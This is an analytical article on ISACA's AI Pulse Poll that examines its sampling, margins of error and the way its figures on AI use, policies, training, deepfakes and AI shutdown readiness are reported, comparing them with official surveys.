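# ISACA's AI Pulse Poll: what it measures, what it has found and how to use its figures

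## How the poll is run and whom it asks

ISACA's AI Pulse Poll is a recurring online survey about artificial intelligence at work. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit, secure and govern computer systems, has run it four times since 2023. The association asks people in those jobs whether their colleagues use AI, whether their employer has an AI policy and provides AI training, and which risks worry them. ISACA and those who quote it often present the answers as facts about organizations, such as that 38 percent of organizations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy in 2026. Whether this is fair depends on who answered and how ISACA reached them, and ISACA has published rather little about either.

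ISACA began in 1969 as the EDP Auditors Association (EDP stood for electronic data processing), later became the Information Systems Audit and Control Association, and now uses only the initials. It has more than 195,000 members in over 190 countries, according to *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), its press release for the latest wave. They work in information security, IT audit, risk, privacy and related fields, which ISACA calls "digital trust". ISACA sells membership, courses, conferences and professional certifications, including CISA for information-systems auditors and CISM for security managers. Certificate holders have to keep earning education credits, for example by attending ISACA's conference sessions, as Shepherd (2026) explains in *Inside ISACA's race to help its members stay current*. ISACA therefore has regular contact with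 many people in these professions, which presumably makes them easy to survey. It now also sells AI courses and credentials, which it advertises in the same releases as the poll results.

A pulse poll is a short survey of what people think at one moment. ISACA also uses the format for other subjects. For example, ISACA (2025) asked 2,963 professionals which technology threats they expected to worry them in 2026.

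### The four waves

| Wave | Fieldwork | Responses worldwide | Responses in Europe | Global release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 29 September to 6 October 2023 | over 2,300 | 334 | 25 October 2023 |
| 2024 | 7 to 22 March 2024 | 3,270 | 601 | 7 May 2024 |
| 2025 | 28 March to 14 April 2025 | 3,029 | 561 | 25 June 2025 |
| 2026 | 6 to 22 February 2026 | over 3,400 | 681 | 5 May 2026 |

Most of the fieldwork dates come from notes at the foot of ISACA's European press releases. These notes give the dates for 2023, 2025 and 2026, with the 2026 dates in *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit*. The rest of the world probably answered in the same weeks, but the global releases for those three years do not give dates to confirm this. For 2024, the global and European releases both give the dates as 7 to 22 March.

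The first wave, *Generative AI 2023*, covered only generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and other media. ISACA later widened the subject to AI in general.

ISACA calls the poll annual, but the spacing is uneven. The second wave came five months after the first, the third about a year after the second, and the fourth about ten months after the third. A chart that spaces the four years equally will therefore make any change between 2023 and 2024 look slower than it was. ISACA published the 2023 results within three weeks of closing the poll, but took about ten weeks in 2025 and 2026. The 38 percent figure published in May 2026 therefore describes February.

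ISACA published two worldwide respondent counts for 2025. The global release, *Digital Trust Pros Say Increased AI Skills and Knowledge Needed* (2025), gives 3,029, while the European release gives "more than 3,200". The European figure was most likely copied from the previous year's release. That release has the same sentence, "more than 3,200 business and IT professionals worldwide", which matches the 2024 total of 3,270. ISACA's press material has other outdated figures. In March 2026 ISACA (2026) told European journalists that it had 180,000 members, while ISACA (2026) gave more than 195,000 in the global version of the same announcement. The larger 2025 count could include people who started the survey but didn't finish it, though nothing in either release suggests this. The better figure to cite for the 2025 wave is 3,029.

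### What ISACA publishes, and what it leaves out

The main product of each wave is a global press release, which ISACA supplements with regional versions and infographics. In 2026 it also released a preview on 23 March, with answers to a handful of questions about shutting down, overseeing and disclosing AI (ISACA, 2026). A blog post, ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), repeated five of the findings. The full results followed in May. The March and May figures come from the same survey, so they count as one piece of evidence even when cited together.

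The regional versions need some care because they mix local and worldwide numbers. KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* (2026), a version for Australia and its neighbors, gives only one percentage for Oceania, stated as "half", and no count of Oceania respondents. All its other figures are global, so a reader could easily mistake the 38 percent for an Australian figure. IDM's *New Study Shows 63% in A/NZ actively use AI at Work* (2023) gave separate percentages for Australia and New Zealand. For Asia in the same year, TimesTech's *30% Asian orgs lack generative AI policies, 65% fear AI exploitation* (2023) reported more than 660 respondents, which would be somewhat over a quarter of the worldwide total. Infographics give even less context. The European edition of ISACA's *Taking the Pulse of AI in 2025* (2025) shows about thirty percentages and no sample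 size.

ISACA's global releases and the text of its 2026 poll page omit details a reader would want when judging the poll. They do not give the questionnaire's exact wording or answer options, how ISACA invited people, how many it invited, what fraction replied, whether it weighted the answers (counted some respondents for more than others to correct a lopsided sample), or what kinds of employer the respondents worked for. The text of the 2026 page offers a summary and comments from three experts (ISACA, 2026).

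These gaps, including the one about weighting, have practical consequences. Europeans made up about 15 percent of responses in 2023 and about 20 percent in 2026, so the worldwide figure could change because the regional mix changed. The effect here is tiny. In 2026, 42 percent of European respondents reported formal policies, against 38 percent globally, and returning Europe's share to 15 percent would lower the global figure by roughly a quarter of a point. A similar shift in the size of respondents' employers, or in their industries, could matter much more, but outsiders cannot calculate its effect.

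### Does ISACA ask only its members?

ISACA doesn't specify whether the poll goes only to its members. It calls respondents digital trust professionals in its global releases and, until 2025, called them "business and IT professionals" in its European ones. Either description could fit a poll of members alone or of a wider group.

The best clue to who answers the AI poll is ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2023* (2023), a full report on security staffing and threats that includes a methodology section. ISACA sent online invitations to people who held its CISM certificate or had registered a job title in information security. Of those, 2,178 completed the survey, and 93 percent of them were ISACA members. If ISACA recruits for the AI poll from the same kind of contact list, which seems likely, then most respondents are members. This inference is uncertain, though, partly because the AI poll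 reaches auditors and privacy staff, whom the cybersecurity survey did not target.

In the same report, 24 percent of respondents worked in technology services and consulting, 21 percent in finance and banking, and 14 percent in government and the military. Retail, wholesale and distribution together made up a low single-digit percentage. If the AI poll's sample is similar, its "organizations" are heavily weighted toward consultancies, banks and public bodies.

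Under that methodology, ISACA also removed the "don't know" answers to some questions before calculating percentages. In the AI poll it evidently kept them for several questions, since it reports them. For the 2026 policy question, the published answers (38 percent formal and comprehensive, 30 percent limited, 25 percent none active) add up to 93 percent. The remaining 7 percent presumably didn't know or picked some other option. Had ISACA dropped them, the headline figure would have been 41 percent instead of 38. ISACA does not state its rule for handling these answers in the AI poll.

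### The margin of error

For the 2024 wave ISACA stated a margin of error of plus or minus 2 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. It gave no margin in the global releases for the other three waves. The number comes from a standard formula:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here *n* is the number of respondents and *p* is the share who gave a particular answer. The product p(1 − p) measures how much individual answers vary. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the respondents give that answer, so pollsters use 0.25 to get a margin large enough for every question. Dividing the product by *n* and taking the square root gives the typical distance between a sample's result and the true share in the population. About 95 percent of random samples give a result within 1.96 times that distance of the true share.

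With 3,270 respondents, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 3,270), or 1.7 percentage points, which ISACA evidently rounded up to 2. The European samples are much smaller, so their margins are wider, at 5.4 points for the 334 respondents of 2023 and 3.8 points for the 681 of 2026. The margin for a change between two waves is wider still, because both waves carry error. A change of less than about 5.6 points between the European results of 2025 and 2026 could be chance alone, as could a change of less than about 2.4 points between the worldwide results of those years.

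This arithmetic applies to a random sample, in which chance decides who is selected and everyone in the population has a known probability of selection. The formula describes how fast chance errors shrink as the sample grows. ISACA doesn't describe a random draw, and as far as its publications show, the AI Pulse Poll has an opt-in sample, made up of people who saw an invitation and chose to answer. The number of responses in 2026 equals less than 2 percent of ISACA's membership, but this isn't a response rate, since nobody outside ISACA knows how many people it asked. The results can be biased if people's choice to answer is related to the answers they give.

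Suppose that 30 percent of the profession works somewhere with a formal AI policy (an invented figure). If those people are one and a half times as likely as the rest to fill in a survey about AI, perhaps because they helped to write the policy, the poll will show 39 percent. If people without a policy are one and a half times as likely to respond, perhaps because the lack of one annoys them, it will show 22 percent. Ten times as many respondents would narrow the margin of error but would not correct either result. Both response patterns are plausible, and nothing ISACA has published helps to choose between them.

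The 2-point margin is best read as a minimum, because it covers only the uncertainty that would remain if ISACA's respondents were effectively a random sample of the profession. Comparisons between waves are somewhat more reliable, since a bias that stays the same each year largely cancels out in the difference between them. That works only if ISACA recruited the same way every time, which it has not documented.

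### One person, one organization?

ISACA polls individuals but usually reports their answers as shares of organizations. The first sentence of its 2024 release cites a poll of 3,270 professionals and concludes that "only 15% of organizations have AI policies". ISACA's *AI Policies are Low, Use is High, and Adversaries are Taking Advantage* (2023) mixes the two units, giving a percentage of "organizations" who "say their companies expressly permit" generative AI.

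ISACA's policy figure estimates the share of professionals in these fields who work somewhere with a formal policy, which can differ widely from the share of organizations that have one. A large bank may employ dozens of ISACA members, while a small manufacturer may employ none, and ISACA has not mentioned any step to detect or merge answers from the same employer. If eleven respondents work at one bank with a formal policy and nine others work at nine small firms without one, 55 percent of respondents report a policy, but only one organization in ten has one. Since big employers probably write formal policies more often than small ones, the share among all organizations is likely to be lower than the poll's figure.

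The margin of error is also too small when respondents share an employer, because two colleagues who describe the same policy supply little more information than one. If respondents came in pairs from the same employer and always agreed, 3,270 answers would provide only as much information as 1,635 independent ones, and the 2024 margin would grow from 1.7 points to 2.4.

A respondent may also not know something that their organization knows. In 2026, 35 percent of European respondents could not tell whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit their employer, and ISACA reported in its headline that a third of European organizations don't know. A privacy officer, for example, may not hear about attacks that the security team has logged.

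Still, there is a good case for asking these people about their employers. A random employee may never have read the AI policy or may not know that one exists. A chief executive may know what the company intends but know little about what happens in practice. IT auditors check whether controls exist and work, which usually means asking to see the policy document, and risk managers and privacy staff often help to draft the rules. On a question such as whether a formal policy is in place, their answers should be more reliable than those of most colleagues.

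Respondents' advantage is smaller on questions outside their own work. An auditor at a company of 20,000 mostly guesses at whether "employees use AI", and in the 2023 wave 35 percent of respondents said they weren't sure about generative AI. The choice of respondents also skews the sample, because an employer that pays for an IT auditor or a privacy officer already takes governance more seriously than one that doesn't. Consultants, who may be numerous among the respondents, could be answering about their own firm or about the client whose systems they inspect. The wording of the question might settle which, but ISACA's releases don't include it.

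## Reading the figures on AI use, policies and training

Between October 2023 and February 2026, the share of ISACA's respondents who reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy at their employer rose from 10 to 38 percent. Many respondents were unsure about AI use at the start of this period, but nearly all reported it by the end. The table gives worldwide results, or European ones where ISACA's releases and poll page have no worldwide figure. For policies it gives both.

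| Share of respondents reporting that | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| employees use AI of any kind | not covered | 70% | 81% | 90% |
| employees use generative AI | over 40% (35% unsure) | 60% | Europe only: nearly 75% | 81% |
| the employer permits generative AI | 28% | 42% | 59% | Europe only: 74% |
| a formal, comprehensive AI policy exists | 10% (generative AI) | 15% | 28% | 38% |
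| the same, in Europe | 10% | 17% | 31% | 42% |
| all staff receive AI training | 6% | Europe only: 12% | 22% | 33% |
| nobody receives AI training | 54% | 40% | 32% | Europe only: 21% |

### Use and permission

The figures on use measure what respondents believe about their colleagues. ISACA (2025) counted everyone who thought employees used AI, with or without permission, so a respondent could answer yes if only a few people had chatbot accounts. The 90 percent for 2026 is the share of respondents who think that at least some colleagues use AI. This is easy to confuse with the share of employees who use it. CIO Insider's *India's AI Boom Faces Reality Check as ROI and Governance Lag* (2026), for example, opens with "86 percent of employees in India", although ISACA had asked 265 Indian professionals about their organizations.

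The 2023 poll covered only generative AI, such as ChatGPT, so its figure of "over 40 percent" is comparable with the 2024 figure of 60 percent for generative AI, not the 70 percent for a broader category of AI. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026) gives a 2026 figure of 81 percent for generative AI, which happens to equal the 2025 figure for AI of any kind.

Changing the wording of a survey question can change the result substantially. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about AI use in any business function, and measured use rose from about 10 percent to about 18 percent (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The new wording presumably accounts for most of that increase, since only a few weeks had passed.

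In 2023, 35 percent of respondents were unsure whether their colleagues used generative AI, so ISACA (2023) suggested that true use was probably much higher than 40 percent. Among respondents who gave a definite answer, about 62 percent or more reported use (40 out of 65), which is roughly the 2024 figure. ISACA's 2024 release doesn't give the share who were unsure that year. If it was small, much of the apparent 20-point rise in five months could come from respondents finding out what their colleagues were already doing.

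Permission is easier to follow because ISACA has published a figure specifically for generative AI in every wave. Infosecurity Magazine's *RSAC* reported that it rose from 28 percent to 42 percent between the first two waves, and it reached 59 percent in 2025. In Europe in 2026, according to ISACA, 74 percent of organizations permitted generative AI and 82 percent permitted AI in general. The European permission figure was three points above the worldwide one in 2024 and four points above in 2025, so about 70 percent is a reasonable guess for the world in 2026.

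In 2025, 59 percent of respondents said their employer permitted generative AI, but only 28 percent reported a formal, comprehensive policy, so at least 31 percent worked somewhere that permitted it without such a policy. The difference between the 59 percent and the 81 percent who reported AI use doesn't measure unauthorized use, because the 81 percent figure also covers other kinds of AI.

### What counts as a policy

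ISACA's releases don't define "formal" or "comprehensive", so one respondent might call a two-page notice on acceptable use a limited policy while a colleague calls it formal and comprehensive. In 2026, 38 percent of respondents reported a formal, comprehensive policy and 30 percent a limited one (ISACA, 2026), which gives 68 percent with some policy. The published answers leave out another 7 percent. *The AI Security Gap* suggests that these respondents didn't know whether a policy existed, because ISACA mentions such uncertainty as one of the alternatives to having a formal policy. The share with some policy was therefore between 68 and 75 percent, depending on how many of those respondents' organizations had one. Citing the 38 percent figure without the word "comprehensive" understates the share of organizations with a policy by at least 30 points.

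The 2023 and 2026 figures for organizations without a policy measure different things, although they are similar. In 2023, more than one in four respondents said their employer had no policy and no plan for one. In 2026, 25 percent said their employer had no active policy, which could include employers that were drafting one. The true share without a policy therefore probably fell considerably between those waves. It is also unclear how many of the newer formal policies replaced limited ones, because ISACA's global releases for 2024 and 2025 don't include a figure for limited policies.

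ISACA specified in a separate summary that the 10 percent figure for 2023 referred to a formal, comprehensive policy on generative AI. A respondent whose employer had a general AI policy might have answered no in 2023 and yes in 2024, which could account for some of the rise from 10 to 15 percent.

Respondents may also be wrong about whether a policy exists. Verì (2026), in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, describes interviews at one software company between July and September 2026. Of 65 people who answered a question about AI policy, 41 were not aware of any policy, 18 were aware of one but unclear on the details, and 6 said they knew the policy and followed it. A pollster who counted each person as a separate organization would have reported that 63 percent of organizations had no AI policy, even though all the answers came from one company. Verì stresses that the answers measure awareness,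 not whether the company had a policy.

The interviewees were chosen because they were available and willing to talk to a colleague, so their percentages don't apply to other companies. The auditors and risk managers in ISACA's poll presumably know their employers' rules better than software staff do. Still, respondents who don't know about a policy lower ISACA's figure, and a policy that hardly anyone else in the company has heard of counts as much as one that everybody follows.

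### Did formal policies spread between 2025 and 2026?

To judge the rise from 28 to 38 percent, one can first ask how large a difference chance would produce between two random samples. The standard error gives the typical size of such a difference when nothing has really changed:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of respondents. With 28 percent of 3,029 and 38 percent of about 3,400, the formula gives √(0.28 × 0.72 / 3,029 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 3,400), or about 1.2 percentage points. The observed ten-point rise is more than eight times as large, and chance alone would almost never produce such a rise in random samples. Respondents who work for the same employer and describe the same policy add to the uncertainty, but the rise could plausibly be due to chance only if each employer had about 19 respondents, all giving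 the same answer.

A change in who answered is a more serious possibility, because ISACA's respondents chose to take part. But a shift in the regional mix cannot be a major cause, because the share with a formal policy rose by similar amounts in Europe and elsewhere. It rose by 11 points in Europe, and subtracting the European respondents from the worldwide totals leaves a rise from about 27 to about 37 percent everywhere else. India had a larger rise, from 32 to 49 percent according to CIO Insider, but Indian respondents were only about 8 percent of the 2026 sample, and without them the worldwide figure would have been 37 percent.

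The size of respondents' employers might have changed too, and ISACA doesn't publish it. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that half of large firms have a formal policy, that a fifth of small firms do, and that 60 percent of respondents work in large firms. The poll then shows:

0.60 × 50% + 0.40 × 20% = 38%

If firms had the same policies but only 27 percent of respondents worked in large firms, the poll would show 28 percent. A change in the mix of respondents could therefore explain the whole rise only if the share working in large firms had more than doubled in ten months, which is hard to believe if ISACA invited similar people both times. A smaller shift is quite possible, and an increase in that share from 50 to 60 percent would have added three points to the poll's result. Most of the rise is therefore probably real for the kinds of employers ISACA's respondents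 work for.

### How firm size affects the result

The same invented firms show why the poll's 38 percent may be far from the share of all organizations. In an economy where large firms are 5 percent of all firms, the true share with a policy is:

0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 20% = 21.5%

The poll overstates it by more than 16 points, though every respondent answered correctly.

UK data on cyber security policies show this effect. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that 31 percent of micro businesses (those with fewer than ten employees) had formal policies covering cyber security risks, compared with 52 percent of small businesses, 75 percent of medium ones and 89 percent of large ones. The overall figure was 36 percent, close to that for micro businesses, because most businesses are that small.

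DSIT's sample had a higher proportion of medium and large businesses than the economy does. Of the 2,112 businesses interviewed, 985 (47 percent) had a cyber security policy, but the published figure is 36 percent because DSIT weights its results to correct for business size. ISACA's figure could need an even larger correction, because few micro businesses are likely to employ an ISACA member. Micro businesses made up more than half of DSIT's interviews, and only 3 percent of the people who answered for them were in a specific IT role.

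### Training, uses and returns

The share of respondents whose employers train all staff in AI rose from 22 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in 2026, again far more than chance would explain in random samples. ISACA doesn't specify in its releases how long or thorough the training must be, so a short video for everyone might count. The share who said their employers train only technical staff was 32 percent in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and 35 percent in 2025.

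ISACA's global release for 2024 gives no figure for the share of respondents reporting AI training for all staff. That share cannot have been above 28 percent, because 40 percent reported no training and 32 percent reported training for technical staff only. ISACA put the European figure at 12 percent. The global figure was probably similar or a little lower, because it was six points below Europe's in 2025.

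In Europe, the share with no training fell from 40 percent in 2024 to 21 percent in 2026. The 2026 release specifies "formal" training, which the 2024 release did not. If the question changed in the same way, employers that offered only informal sessions may have been counted as having no training in 2026, and the real fall would be larger than the published one.

ISACA's figures on what employees use AI for need more caution. The share of respondents who reported using it to create written content was 65 percent in 2023, 33 in 2024, 52 in 2025 and 62 in 2026. Creating written content is the most obvious use of generative AI, and it is very unlikely to have halved in the five months between the 2023 and 2024 polls. The 2023 percentages may refer only to respondents who said that employees used generative AI. In that case, 65 percent would be little more than a quarter of the whole sample,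 and the trend would be a steady rise. ISACA does not state the base for either poll.

By 2026, increasing productivity had also reached 62 percent, followed by automating repetitive tasks (50 percent) and analyzing large amounts of data (49 percent). These categories overlap, because someone who automates a task usually does so to be more productive. For automation in 2025, ISACA's website gives 40 percent, but the version ISACA sent through Business Wire gives 50 percent. The lower figure is more likely to be right, since the figure for Europe was 42 percent.

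The 2026 poll also asked about return on investment, meaning what organizations gained from AI relative to what they spent. According to ISACA (2026), 22 percent of respondents said it had met or exceeded their expectations, 20 percent reported limited returns, 23 percent said it was too early to tell and 22 percent didn't know. The published results do not account for the remaining 13 percent. Of the 42 percent who gave a verdict, slightly more than half were satisfied. The 78 percent outside the first group should not all be counted as disappointed, because many of them gave no verdict.

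IT auditors and privacy officers rarely calculate such returns themselves. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives at American, British, German and Australian firms related questions. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Respondents who told ISACA it was too early to judge were probably in a similar position.

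### Why official surveys find less AI use

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey represents all American businesses with employees, except farms (Newsroom America, *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data*, 2026). The bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a total of 1.2 million (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026), and asks whether they used AI in any business function during the past two weeks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, a period that includes ISACA's latest fieldwork, 17 to 20 percent said yes (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). By early October 2026 the share had reached 24.6 percent (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

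Firm size and industry explain part of the gap between these figures and ISACA's 90 percent. The bureau's main figure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. When the bureau weights businesses by employment, AI use rises to 32 percent, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37 percent. The bureau also found that 34 percent of businesses in finance and insurance and 40 percent in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14 percent in retail. Employers like those of ISACA's respondents are thus about twice as likely to use AI as the average business, but even their rates are less than half of ISACA's 90 percent.

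The question asked probably explains most of the remaining gap. A manager answering for a business may say no if the company hasn't adopted any AI, even when some employees use a chatbot on their own, while ISACA's respondents would say yes. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks people in the United States about their own use of generative AI for work, about 41 percent reported such use in November 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). If every employee independently had a 41 percent chance of using it, a firm with five employees would have a 93 percent chance of having at least one user. Users are more concentrated in some firms than this assumes, but a figure near 90 percent is unsurprising for larger organizations.

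In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69 percent of executives said their firm actively used AI. This is much closer to ISACA's result, though it too counts firms. Surveys of businesses can evidently differ by a factor of three depending on which firms they include and how they define use.

Europe shows a similar gap. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks enterprises with at least ten employees whether they use AI technologies to conduct their business, according to BTA's *8.55% of Bulgarian Enterprises with 10 or More Employees Use AI*. The share that did was 13.5 percent in 2024 and about 20 percent in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). ISACA's European figures for those years were 73 and 83 percent. National results in the Eurostat survey ranged from 5.2 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark, so where ISACA's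 European respondents work could also affect its figures. In Ireland, the national statistics office, the CSO, found that 57.7 percent of large enterprises and 17.2 percent of small ones used AI in 2025.

The British cyber security survey comes closest to ISACA's questions on governance. According to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, it uses a random probability sample and interviews the person most responsible for cyber security at each business. Between August and December 2025, 31 percent of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. DSIT asked this group whether they had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI, and 24 percent said yes. That is about 7 percent of all British businesses. By comparison, 42 percent of ISACA's European respondents reported a formal, comprehensive AI policy a few months later.

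These two results can both be true, because a business can have an AI policy that doesn't deal with cyber security, and it can manage AI risks without a formal policy. The British figure also includes many micro businesses, most of which don't use AI. None of the official surveys described here covers whether businesses have a formal, comprehensive AI policy, so there is no direct outside check on ISACA's 38 percent.

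## Reading the figures on misinformation, deepfakes and AI incidents

The poll's figures on risk mostly record what respondents fear, what they expect or how they rate their own abilities. The table gives worldwide results, with a dash where ISACA's global releases have no figure.

| Share of respondents who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| named misinformation and disinformation as a top AI risk | 77% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
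| named privacy violations | 68% | – | 69% | 74% |
| named social engineering | 63% | – | 63% | 60% |
| named loss of intellectual property | 58% | – | 53% | 58% |
| named job displacement | 35% | – | 40% | 42% |
| worried that bad actors would exploit generative AI | 57% | 60% | 61% | – |
| called AI risks an immediate priority | under a third | 35% | 42% | 45% |
| felt confident of detecting AI-made misinformation | – | unclear | 30% | 41% |

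### What respondents worry about

ISACA's *The AI Reality*, the global release for 2024, reports "81% saying the top AI risk is misinformation/disinformation", which reads as if four in five respondents had ranked it first. But respondents could evidently name several risks, since the five shares published for 2026 add up to 316 percent, an average of at least three each. It is safer to write that 82 percent named misinformation among the top risks.

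The label also doesn't specify who is harmed. One respondent may be thinking of false stories that sway voters, and another of a forged message that persuades a clerk to pay a fake invoice. The second case overlaps with social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money, passwords or access.

Concern about misinformation has hardly changed since 2024, and the differences are no larger than chance would produce in random samples. The earlier rise from 77 to 81 percent could reflect the poll's switch from asking about generative AI to asking about AI in general. Concern about privacy violations and concern about loss of intellectual property each rose by five points between 2025 and 2026, more than chance would explain.

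ISACA labeled its figures on worry about bad actors inconsistently. It described the 57 percent of 2023 and the 61 percent of 2025 as "very or extremely worried", but the 60 percent of 2024 as "worried or very worried". If the 2024 poll used different answer labels, its figure doesn't belong in the series. But the release was probably loosely worded, since Infosecurity Magazine reported the same 60 percent as "very or extremely worried". If so, the figures are comparable, and worry rose by about four points in a year and a half.

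The share calling AI risks an immediate priority has grown more, by at least 12 points since 2023. ISACA reported that in that first wave another 29 percent said managing AI risk was a longer-term priority for their organization, and 23 percent said their organization had no plans to consider it. Through 2025, ISACA presented the "immediate priority" figure as describing respondents' organizations. Its 2026 release leaves out the words "for their organization", and a commentary on the poll (ISACA, 2026) refers to respondents who "see AI risks as an urgent priority", which sounds more like a personal opinion. The three-point rise in the latest wave is small enough that a change of wording could explain it.

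The results on ethics are easy to misread in a similar way. In 2024, 34 percent of respondents believed that organizations were paying sufficient attention to ethical standards for AI, Infosecurity Magazine reported. ISACA's published figure for 2026, 11 percent, leaves out people who agreed but not *strongly*, so the two numbers don't show a sharp fall.

### Deepfakes

In 2025, 66 percent of respondents expected deepfake threats to become more sophisticated and widespread within 12 months, and 21 percent said their organization was investing in tools to detect and mitigate them. In Europe the figures were 71 and 18 percent, which ISACA called "a significant security gap".

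The first number is a forecast, and the second is based on what respondents reported about their employers' spending, though they may not see the whole security budget. At least 45 percent of respondents expected the threat to grow but reported no investment, even if everyone who did report investment also expected growth. So there is a mismatch between what these professionals expect and what they see their employers doing. But the poll didn't measure losses, and it doesn't show that organizations without such tools suffered more fraud than those with them.

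A company can also defend itself without a detection tool by requiring staff to call back on a known number before paying anyone, which works whether or not they recognize a cloned voice. For *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, surveyed 536 security and IT practitioners. Asked to choose the three defenses that had worked best against AI threats, 45 percent picked user awareness training, 39 percent picked review by human analysts, and 23 percent picked security controls specific to AI. An employer that spent its money on training would be counted as a non-investor in ISACA's figure.

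ISACA's 2026 releases and the text of its poll page contain no deepfake result, so the two 2025 figures are the latest available, and the 12 months covered by their forecast have now passed. It is hard to establish whether the forecast came true. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 22,364 complaints related to AI. These made up about 2 percent of the 1,008,597 complaints filed that year and about 4 percent of reported losses ($893 million of $20.9 billion), according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*.

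These totals cover complaints that mentioned AI, and a victim who never realized that a voice was synthetic would have had no reason to mention it. The FBI says the true figures could be higher, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. But the category also includes uses of AI other than deepfakes, and some victims may have blamed AI wrongly.

Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, leaving about $261 million for every other kind of AI-related crime. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect payments, is a bigger threat to employers than investment scams. According to the FBI, it cost $3 billion in 2025, including cases that didn't involve AI. Even if all of the remaining $261 million came from business email compromise, AI would have been involved in less than 9 percent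 of that crime's reported losses. The FBI counted AI separately for the first time in this edition, so there is no earlier AI figure for comparison.

If the SANS respondents are right, attempts are much more common than these losses suggest. Forty-five percent of the practitioners said they had observed or experienced deepfake content in an attack. Bromiley doesn't specify whether this is a share of all respondents or only of the 78 percent whose organizations had confirmed or suspected AI-enabled attacks. If it is the latter, the figure is about 35 percent of the whole sample. Respondents could also have seen a deepfake without losing money to one. The survey had 14 sponsors, including Fortinet, Microsoft and Wiz (SANS Institute, 2026), and many of them sell security products.

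Concern about deepfakes in the SANS survey fell from 73 percent in 2025 to 61 percent in 2026. Bromiley attributes the drop to deepfakes having become routine work for security teams, who no longer dreaded them in the same way. A change in who answered the survey could also explain it. If Bromiley is right, though, worry can fall while attacks increase, which is a reason not to treat ISACA's worry figures as a measure of the threat.

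### Confidence is not skill

The share of ISACA's respondents who felt confident that they could detect AI-powered misinformation rose from 30 percent in 2025 to 41 percent in 2026. On its website, ISACA introduced this result with the words "detection capability is improving". The version that ISACA (2026) sent through Business Wire gives only the percentages, which is better because respondents rated their own ability and ISACA describes no test of it.

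A test would show people a mixture of genuine and synthetic material and score their judgments. It needs both kinds because someone who called everything fake would get a perfect score on synthetic material alone. Comparing the scores with people's confidence would show whether confident people judged more accurately. Without that comparison, the 11-point rise could come from real improvement, from training courses that made people feel prepared, or from greater familiarity with AI.

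Respondents also said the task was getting harder. ISACA reports that in Europe in 2026, 71 percent said AI-powered phishing and social engineering had become more difficult to spot, and 58 percent said AI had made it significantly harder to authenticate digital information. Confidence and difficulty can rise together if people's skills improve faster than the fakes do, but the poll can't show whether that has happened.

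Published accounts of the 2024 results conflict. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 20 percent of respondents were confident in their own ability and 23 percent in their company's. ISACA (2024) reported that 20 percent were "not at all confident" in themselves, and the same share in their organizations. Both could be true if most people were somewhere in between, but someone may have confused the two ends of the scale in one of the accounts. The apparent rise from 20 to 30 to 41 percent shouldn't be cited until ISACA clarifies the 2024 figure.

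In 2026 only 36 percent were confident in their organization's ability, compared with 41 percent who were confident in their own. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that respondents overrate themselves, because an attacker who writes to many employees has to fool only one. If each of 20 recipients had a 90 percent chance of spotting a fake, the chance that all of them would spot it would be about 12 percent (0.9 to the power of 20).

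### Stopping, overseeing and disclosing AI

In the preview that ISACA (2026) released in March, 56 percent of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 32 percent believed it would take no more than an hour and 7 percent said it would take longer. Among those who gave a time, about four in five said an hour or less. These are estimates, and ISACA doesn't report whether anyone had timed a shutdown. "An AI system" could also mean anything from a chatbot subscription, which an administrator can cancel in minutes, to a fraud model that a bank's payments depend on.

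In Europe, 59 percent of respondents didn't know how long a shutdown would take, and 21 percent said half an hour or less. ISACA inferred that a compromised system could run unchecked for over half an hour in the majority of organizations. The answers don't support this, because at most 20 percent gave a longer time. The inference depends on counting "don't know" answers as slow shutdowns.

Worldwide, 12 percent of respondents said their organization had a documented shutdown process and tested it regularly, and 39 percent didn't know whether there was a documented process. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* (2026) puts the share with any sort of process at 20 percent.

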